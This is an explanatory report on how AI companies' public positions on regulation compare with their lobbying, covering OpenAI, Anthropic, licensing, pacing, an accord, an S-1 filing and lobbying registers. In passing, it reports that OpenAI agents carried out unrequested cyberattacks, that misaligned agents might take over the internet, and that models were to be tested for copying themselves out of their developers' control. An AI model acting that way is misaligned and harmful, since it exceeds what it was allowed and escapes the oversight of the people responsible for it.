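# AI companies' public statements on regulation compared with their lobbying records

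## What a regulatory position is and how lobbying can depart from it

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper asking them not to subject its general-purpose systems to the stricter requirements of the AI Act, a law the EU was then drafting.

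The licensing call was public, and was the centrepiece of Altman's testimony according to *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. The European paper was unpublished until June 2023, when Billy Perrigo wrote about it in TIME. His article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, drew on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests, and it includes the company's reply. Whether the licensing call conflicts with the European paper depends on what counts as a company's position, and explaining that requires some terms.

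A company's *stated position* is what it or its leaders say in public about regulation. Its *lobbying position* is what it, or someone acting for it, asks officials to do about a particular rule. The *gap* is the difference between the two, and it is meaningful only when both concern the same kind of rule. This section is concerned with *binding rules*, which are legal duties that a public authority can enforce. No public authority can enforce a voluntary commitment, so a company can publish a safety policy, follow it for years and then drop it. Enthusiasm for voluntary commitments is therefore poor evidence that a company wants binding rules.

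Lobbying, in the broad sense, is any attempt to influence what legislators, regulators or their staff decide, though legal definitions differ between the US and the EU. Direct lobbying means contacting those people through meetings, letters or proposed amendments. Indirect lobbying goes through others who influence them, such as academics, journalists, standards bodies or voters.

### The rules at issue

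The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Providers must, with some exceptions, document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Providers can follow the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so a company that refuses to sign is not necessarily rejecting the Act.

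Much of the argument in the United States has been over state bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the state enacted SB 53, a less demanding law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Preemption is a federal law or measure that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A company that favours it may want one national rule or no rule, and a good first check is whether the federal text replaces the state duties with any of its own.

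### How companies reach lawmakers

Legislators who know little about a technology ask people who know more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies that supply this expertise have their own interests at stake. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this influence works in AI policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people in US civil society, three with people at EU think tanks and one with a British think-tank expert. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The team did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table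 of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which risks and which kinds of rule officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials in private, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or supply researchers whose work reaches officials |
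| Information management | 9 | Withhold or select facts about models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Draw on the prestige and technical standing of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content, co-host media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Support candidates, offer speaking engagements |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more material than they can assess |

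These counts show how many experts thought each channel important, not how often companies use it or whether it works, and the sample was not random. They do suggest a limit on any study of official records, because registers and campaign filings include at least some advocacy and donations but little agenda-setting, which nearly every interviewee named. An interviewee at a US think tank thought that voluntary safety policies were a way to set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what companies already do.

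Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Capture is different from a gap between what a company says publicly and what it lobbies for. A company can say one thing, lobby for another and lose, which leaves a gap but no capture. Capture can also occur without a gap, when a company lobbies openly for a law against the public interest and gets it. Most of the interviewees did not think that capture already described US policy on general-purpose AI. When they worried about it, most had in mind rules that were too weak, or no rules at all.

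### Three kinds of gap

In an *opposite-direction gap*, a company supports a kind of rule in public and opposes it in private. OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and 2023 is an obvious candidate, but not a clear case. Altman wanted licences for models above some level of capability, and the European paper argued that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was not by itself high-risk, but a person could hold both views. Wei and colleagues write that many industry players who support regulation of general-purpose AI in public are much less supportive in private. However, they cite two press reports for this, one of them by Perrigo, and give no count of interviews.

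A *specificity gap* is support for regulation in general combined with opposition to every actual text. The best historical example is the response to the US Social Security Act of 1935, which introduced compulsory old-age and unemployment insurance. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) describes how business representatives typically declared vague support for the concept, then attacked the "details" and urged delaying the bill or splitting it up. Edwin Witte, the law's chief architect, thought they aimed to defeat all or most of it. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, made a related charge against OpenAI after reading its European paper for Perrigo. He said the company asks politicians for regulation and boasts of its safety measures, but objects when someone proposes making those measures the legal minimum. Showing a specificity gap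 requires evidence that a company opposed each of a series of texts, so one paper about one draft law is not enough.

The *channel gap*, in which a company says nothing about a bill while its trade association opposes it, is harder to see. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two interviewees at EU think tanks said that larger members may have more control over an association's decisions. A large developer might praise regulation in an essay and stay silent on a particular bill while its membership dues help pay for letters against that bill. Those letters may also carry more weight than one from the company would, since they look like the consensus of an industry. But the developer's silence is ambiguous, because it may have argued for the bill inside the association and lost.

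### Why a true position is hard to observe

Even a complete lobbying record would show only what companies asked for. Hacker and Pierson argue that political actors often state a *strategic preference*, a position based on what seems achievable, which may differ from what they would most like.

They illustrate this with policy options arranged along a line. Actor A prefers options further to the left, and actor B prefers options further to the right. Suppose Congress is considering only two options, both near the right-hand end, and picks the more moderate one. A has won the vote, but B has got most of what it wanted, and the question is why Congress wasn't considering any options near the left-hand end. The same reasoning applies to endorsements. If a company backs a mild AI bill when the likely alternative is a strict one, we learn that it prefers the mild bill to the strict one, but not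 whether it prefers the mild bill to no bill at all.

Occasionally a business leader admits that the positions executives support differ from what they believe. In October 1934, Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a private meeting of employers how the business leaders on a government advisory council were handling unemployment insurance. He said almost all of them thought they should oppose it, but "their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in."

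An opposing school, whose studies Paster also surveys, argues that employers often backed social policy because they expected it to raise productivity and profits. Peter Swenson, a political scientist and leading member of that school, holds that large firms wanted the state to take over benefits they were already paying for, so that they could compete better with smaller firms that paid none. He points out that businesses expressed support in private meetings too. Similarly, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warn that incumbent AI companies might use "strategic lobbying" to keep new firms out. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices so that competitors have to match them. On this account, the call for regulation is both sincere and self-interested.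 The interviews give this account only modest support. Three of the 17 touched on competition, and in one of those an economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, tried to settle the older dispute with the case of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for the elderly passed in 1965. He lists four reasons to misstate a preference. An actor may overstate its support for a feasible outcome to head off a worse one, or trade support for a place in the negotiations. It may accept a policy it dislikes because of the policy's effect on later politics. It may also withhold support from a bill it likes, hoping for further concessions. A company on record as opposing an AI bill "unless amended" may therefore still prefer the bill to nothing, contrary to the usual suspicion that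 companies support regulation less than they claim.

His remedy is to compare what the same actor says at different times and to different audiences. John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee that handled Medicare, urged colleagues in 1962 to tell voters that such a programme was "not necessary". After the Democratic landslide of November 1964 made some version of it nearly certain, he proposed a federal insurance plan of his own, though there had been no sudden change in the economy. The committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, defended his record on Medicare to groups of elderly constituents but said almost nothing about it to chambers of commerce, even after the law had passed.

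Byrnes warmly endorsed his own plan in a closed committee session and was then dismayed when Mills adopted it. Broockman concludes from this that private statements can be strategic too. The same can be true of lobbying papers, because even a confidential letter is written for the official who will read it.

One reason to give public statements less weight than letters comes from the economics of *cheap talk*, meaning statements that have no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative. In their example, a firm must give a candidate, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding job 0. If it is low, the demanding job is worth 0 and the undemanding job 1. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can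 believe her. But if the demanding job is worth 2 to her even when her ability is low, she will claim high ability in either case, and a firm that began with even odds learns nothing from her claim. When interests partly overlap, talk can still convey some information, though imprecisely.

A general call for AI regulation reveals little about whether a company wants binding rules, because the call earns goodwill either way and need not lead to any action. Support for a named bill is just as easy to express but more informative, because it may persuade legislators to pass the bill, which a company that dreaded the bill would not want. Even then, the company may support the bill because it likes it or only because it fears the alternative.

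### Innocent explanations

A company can be sincere even when its lobbying appears to contradict its public statements. In the simplest case, it wants binding safety rules but thinks a particular bill defines its terms badly or puts the duty on the wrong firm. One test of whether the objection is real is whether the company proposed wording that fixed the fault and kept the duty, or wording that removed the duty. Another is how it responded to a later bill that met the objection.

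Companies also change their minds, for several reasons. Hacker and Pierson mention a genuine reassessment, a reorganisation of the firm in response to a policy, and a change in which firms exist. OpenAI partly gave this kind of explanation in its reply to Perrigo, saying that the draft Act had evolved substantially since September 2022 and that the company had since spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. This is plausible because ChatGPT came out in the months between the paper and the testimony. Broockman's method is harder to apply to AI than to Medicare because the politics and the technology have been changing at the same time, so statements made within weeks of each other are the safest to compare.

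In May 2023, the same month as the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He later withdrew the warning, but the company's discontent with the European text was still ongoing and public that month. This fits a third innocent explanation, that a company may hold different views on regulation in different jurisdictions. It may prefer a licensing agency in Washington to a list of high-risk uses in Brussels, or one federal standard to fifty state laws. Such a preference is easier to believe when the company has backed an actual text in the jurisdiction it says it prefers. Otherwise, it can respond to each jurisdiction's proposal by favouring a rule that another is supposed to write.

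Finally, a company's public statements and its lobbying may come from different people. Its chief executive may sincerely call for regulation while its policy staff in another capital work to narrow a draft, and neither may have consulted the other. The US Chamber of Commerce split in this way over social security. Its president, Henry Harriman, thought some social security law was inevitable and wanted business to focus on making it acceptable. In May 1935 the Chamber repudiated his approach and passed resolutions against the New Deal, including the Social Security bill.

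## What AI companies have said in public about regulation

Altman's licensing proposal of May 2023 was more specific than most of what AI companies have said about regulation since. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman listed three. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could withdraw the licence. Models would have to meet safety standards, which would include passing tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control. Independent auditors would check that companies complied.

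Six days later OpenAI extended the idea to other countries. In the post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced projects would probably need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold. They also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, an idea that mostly disappeared from company statements until 2026.

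Microsoft came closest to agreeing when its president, Brad Smith, called that same month for a US agency to license highly capable models. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave regulation to existing agencies, advised by a technical body, rather than create a new department for AI. In July Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in October that governments start with an international scientific panel like the one on climate change and perhaps build up to an inspectorate.

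Meta and the French developer Mistral did not join in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against regulating research and development, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU's AI Act should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Both companies were releasing models for anyone to download, which would be hard to do under a licensing system. Because they opposed regulation publicly, their statements are less likely to differ from their lobbying. A small gap between the two therefore doesn't show that a company supports regulation.

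In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if companies refused. Four months later, he launched xAI to build such systems.

### From licences to a light touch

In May 2025 Altman testified again, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of European-style regulation. Altman said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He asked for a light federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules.

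Altman's shift from supporting licences in 2023 to opposing approvals in 2025 is the clearest reversal in the public record of any large developer. A developer holds a licence, while each product needs an approval, but the two testimonies still conflict because in 2023 he also wanted models to pass tests before release. Each testimony suited its audience, so either could have been strategic. In 2023 senators of both parties were interested in a new agency, and by 2025 the White House and the committee's majority opposed that kind of regulation. Altman may also have changed his mind because Chinese developers had come much closer to the frontier between the two testimonies.

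Anthropic, by contrast, moved toward supporting state regulation. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal rule. In September Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 while the legislature was still considering it. The company wrote that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

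### Slowing down, with conditions

In 2026 the main subject changed from licences to the speed of AI development. In January Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

Anthropic made its own proposal on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, a post by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. The post is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Scientific American and others quoted the sentence in which Anthropic favoured giving the world "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported this as urging an industrywide pause, although in that sentence Anthropic favoured only making a pause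 possible.

Quartz (2026) described the proposal as a way for leading developers and governments to slow down together. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), global peers would have to agree, and there would have to be a way to enforce the agreement. Anthropic could not meet either condition alone, so the post did not immediately require the company to do anything. The post appeared a few days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

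Around the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead et al., *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The letter did not commit their employers to anything, but by mid-September Amodei and Altman had both started using the word "pace".

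Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company. Anthropic committed to this on its own and called on governments to require it of the other companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

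The evaluators were the only unconditional part of the plan. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." This is a reasonable argument for coordination, but it also means that Anthropic expected to lose little from the rest of the plan if its competitors had to slow down too.

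In September, OpenAI called it "absurd" to race forward at all costs, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Altman then wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he also backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. On 23 September, he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

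OpenAI's promise to slow down without waiting for Congress is less conditional than Anthropic's June proposal, but it concerns what OpenAI will do, not what the law should require of it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports Altman as saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost and would be worth it. The size of that cost is uncertain. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier, and a company already short of capacity may give up less by slowing down.

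Amodei turned to legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an early outline of a US law with five elements:

- a duty to assess the risks of commercially released models
- tests and audits
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- a speed limit, meant to stop AI development from becoming fully self-improving
- pacing of the frontier

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes the essay's positions that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with that law should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness.

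This is a call for binding rules, and it is less conditional than the June post because Congress could pass such a law without waiting for China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answered the obvious objection by saying the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei had become more negative about pausing. In June his company wanted the world to have the option, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." The two statements are just about compatible, since one can want an option without expecting to use it, but the June headlines alone would give a reader the wrong idea of the company's position.

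Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei has dropped the wrong condition. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If so, dropping the international condition makes a law easier to pass but less useful. A researcher coding these statements can record the change without settling that dispute.

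### The White House accord

Between Amodei's two essays, six companies made a joint commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump had adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Mistral were not among them. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

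1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
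4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these commitments is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The text's only comment on making the agreement law is that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found that participants were already interpreting it differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility"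 for safety. Both interpretations fit the wording, so a company's signature does not show whether it sees the agreement as a step towards binding rules or a substitute for them.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. The summary in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, mentions the administration's plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Four of the companies then created the Frontier Model Forum. Its aims, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, included developing best practices and sharing information with lawmakers. President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress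 did not turn the commitments into law.

### Coding a statement

Four questions make statements like these easier to compare.

*Which rule does the statement concern?* The answer should be the narrowest rule that the speaker's words support. "We need regulation" supports none.

*Would the rule bind?* Promises, accords and industry standards do not, even when companies keep them.

When a company attaches conditions to its support for a rule, it matters most who can satisfy them. An American legislator can act on a company's offer to accept a rule once the US government adopts it, but nobody in particular can act on an offer to accept it once every leading developer in the world agrees.

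*Would the rule burden the speaker?* A rule burdens a company if the company has to do something new or stop doing something profitable. The coder should also note whether rivals would bear the same burden, because a shared burden may leave the company's market position unchanged or even improve it.

Here are the answers for three statements.

| Question | Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | Anthropic on SB 53, September 2025 | Anthropic on pausing, June 2026 |
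|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule? | US licence for AI above a capability level | A named California bill | None yet, only an option to slow or pause |
| Would it bind? | Yes, the agency could withdraw the licence | Yes, the state could fine violators | Only if governments could enforce it |
| What conditions? | None stated | None, though it preferred federal law | Global peers agree, enforcement exists |
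| Cost to the speaker? | Substantial, shared with rivals | Low, mostly existing practice | None until used, then high and shared |

The fourth row took the most judgment. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before the hearing, so it would have been among the first companies to need a licence. But a licence requirement also keeps out newcomers, and Altman's threshold was too vague to tell how many rivals would have needed one. "Substantial" therefore refers only to the burden of complying, not to the net effect on OpenAI.

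Complying with SB 53 took much less work for Anthropic, because the company already published the kind of safety framework that the bill required. Anthropic's endorsement supported a binding rule, but it also fits the suspicion that large companies want the law to require what they already do.

The June 2026 post is also difficult because a coder who relied on the headlines would enter "pause" in the first row and "yes" in the second. Coders should therefore work from the speaker's own sentences. They should also record the date, since the same company can give different answers six months apart.

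Of these three statements, the one about the most definite rule also placed the least burden on the company that made it. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to keep the four answers separate. If the answers were combined into a single score, the heavy burden of a hypothetical pause would offset the absence of any actual rule.

### Statements made under legal liability

A speech about regulation carries little legal risk. Even a Senate witness under oath, who can be prosecuted for knowingly lying about a fact, takes almost no legal risk by recommending that Congress create a regulatory agency. By contrast, a company that wants to sell shares to the public in the US must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or is misleading because of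 what it omits.

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. The risk section runs to 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risks range from a dispute with the Pentagon to Amodei's reputation. An amended version in early November added text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

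*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces what Anthropic told investors about regulation. The company said that it has advocated regulation of frontier AI and expects to continue, particularly for industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development. It said such measures "would apply to us and could increase our compliance burdens", and could also affect when it releases models and slow its growth. It also warned that regulators could use its safety disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent competitors.

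These passages are useful for coding because Anthropic answers the fourth question in its own words, in a document where a false account of its past advocacy could be expensive. They also make it harder for Anthropic to tell the public later that it never sought such rules.

The S-1 is more guarded than the essays. In September Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. The S-1's passage on existential risk says that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. On that reading, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will take other steps to pace development only if the whole industry does, and it tells investors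 that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The position on pacing matches what Amodei had already said in public, but the claim about recursive self-improvement is harder to reconcile with an essay that says it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all."

The S-1 expresses general support for standards, but a risk factor is written to inform investors, not to lobby officials, and it does not show which clauses of a bill Anthropic would accept or try to delete. That requires something more specific, such as the bill that the company was quietly pitching to lawmakers in October, according to a Politico report cited by Lansing. The bill would reportedly let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

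Risk factors also give a distorted picture, because lawyers include almost anything that might hurt the share price. A warning given in advance is a defence if the event happens. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes a warning in the same S-1 that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and scale faster. This would sound like an argument against regulation in a speech, but Anthropic also describes its own campaign for regulation in the filing. The two are consistent, because a company can favour a rule that it expects to be costly.

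Comparison with other companies is limited. OpenAI has no equivalent filing. Basu reports that Altman said in September that the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are already listed and publish risk factors every year. These have warned that AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, could raise costs or restrict products, but any company subject to those laws would have to disclose this, whatever its opinion of them.

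Anthropic's S-1 lists the company's own advocacy as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company foresees possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. If so, its calls for regulation are not quite cheap talk in the economists' sense, because they can hurt the company whether or not a law follows. They can also help it, since Amodei writes in his second essay that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. It is unclear from the S-1 whether the company gains or loses on balance by speaking.

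## Lobbying registers in Washington and Brussels

A company that lobbies the US federal government must report on it every quarter. Knowingly breaking the reporting rules can bring a fine of up to $200,000, and doing so corruptly can bring up to five years in prison. These reports are good evidence that a company lobbied, which subjects it lobbied on and how much it spent in total. They rarely show what the company asked for, and the EU's register has the same weakness.

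### Who has to register in Washington

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to people who contact members of Congress, their staff or senior executive officials for pay. An employee or consultant counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one such contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company with a lobbyist on its staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register if a client pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. Outside firms register separately for each client, as the law firm Akin Gump did for OpenAI, so one company's lobbying often appears in several filers' reports.

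The definition of a lobbying contact excludes testimony to a congressional committee, speeches, articles and comments that an agency has publicly invited. A chief executive who visits senators a few times a quarter normally stays below the 20% threshold. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government their models for cybersecurity checks before release. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers from both parties, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI would not normally have to list him as a lobbyist for those meetings.

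The Act also covers only federal lobbying. Companies report their lobbying on California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act to those states, and some state registers record whether a lobbyist supports or opposes a bill.

OpenAI did not register in-house lobbyists until the autumn of 2023, months after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. It therefore has no federal lobbying reports of its own from the time of that testimony, so researchers cannot use the US register to check its best-known call for binding rules.

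### What an LD-2 report contains

Registered companies and firms file a report on form LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It contains:

- the company's total spending on lobbying, or the firm's income from the client, to the nearest $10,000
- general issue areas, which the filer picks from a fixed list that has no code for AI
- specific issues, in the filer's own words
- the chambers of Congress and the agencies that the lobbyists contacted
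- the lobbyists' names, with past government posts for those who are new to the client

The US lobbying disclosure form has no field for the company's position on an issue, the time its lobbyists spent on it or the officials they met. The law requires filers to list bill numbers as far as practicable, but some list them more fully than others.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter discloses more than most. It lists fourteen bills, including the annual defence bill and two on AI chip exports, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The company's seven lobbyists contacted both chambers, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. But the entries follow the pattern "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", so readers cannot tell from them whether Anthropic wanted a bill passed, amended or defeated.

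Researchers cannot measure the gap between a company's public statements and its lobbying if they infer its lobbying position from those statements, because the two will always agree. For example, Anthropic has long argued for strict controls on chip exports, so it probably supported the bills that would tighten them. That inference may well be right, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's lobbying matched its statements.

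OpenAI discloses much less. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025, the full entry for the computer industry is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The company named no bills. In December 2025, the President signed an executive order that tried to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI's lobbyists were in contact with the White House that quarter, but the report does not show whether they discussed the order or what they said about it.

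Filers may say whether they supported or opposed a bill, but the rules don't require it. In a report for the same quarter on congress.wiki, one filer wrote that it "lobbied in support of" legislation to rein in large technology companies. A company that omits its position may simply be following its lawyers' usual practice, so the omission is weak evidence that it has something to hide.

The lobbyists' previous jobs are sometimes the most specific information in a lobbying report. Anthropic (2026) added three lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of 2026. One had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate after more than a decade on Senator Patty Murray's staff. Another had been deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026, and the third had worked for the House Financial Services Committee until 2012. These jobs give some idea of whom Anthropic can reach,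 mostly on the Democratic side, but not of what it wants from them.

### A report with ten subjects

The reports of outside firms raise a further difficulty, which the Substack writer cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, illustrates with a filing from the last quarter of 2024. Microsoft paid $60,000 that quarter to West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm now called S3 Group. The firm reported three lobbyists and put the following subjects into a single entry:

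- emerging technologies
- artificial intelligence
- cloud computing
- supply chain security
- Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post
- privacy
- proposals on government surveillance and data collection

Two more entries covered antitrust and competition policy, and a pair of patent bills.

The $60,000 fee covers ten subjects, and AI's share could be anywhere from almost none of it to almost all. Counting the whole fee as AI lobbying would overstate the amount unless the lobbyists discussed nothing else. Dividing it evenly would give AI $6,000, but nothing in the filing supports an even split.

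cainhillier looked up the three lobbyists on LinkedIn. All were lawyers. One had worked for Democrats including Senator Amy Klobuchar, one had spent eight years with the Republican leader Mitch McConnell, and one had spent five years at the Justice Department. Klobuchar chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee at the time, so a reader might guess that competition policy was the real job. The filing neither supports nor rules out that guess.

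Bundling also makes keyword searches unreliable. When cainhillier searched for filings on preemption, nearly all the results concerned financial institutions, because preemption of state AI laws became a prominent subject only in mid-2025. A search for "safety" returned filings on both child safety and the control of advanced AI. Technology companies lobby on both, and a company might well support rules on one and oppose them on the other.

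### How much the companies spend

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. The quarterly figures add up to the same totals. Anthropic reported $1.56 million for the first quarter, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives $1.97 million for the second. OpenAI spent $1.02 million in the first quarter and $1.2 million in the second. PYMNTS compares OpenAI's total with the same period of 2022 but probably meant 2025, since OpenAI had not yet registered to lobby in 2022.

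Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). It also spent the most a year earlier, $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose much faster, to about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, which was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the three companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026.

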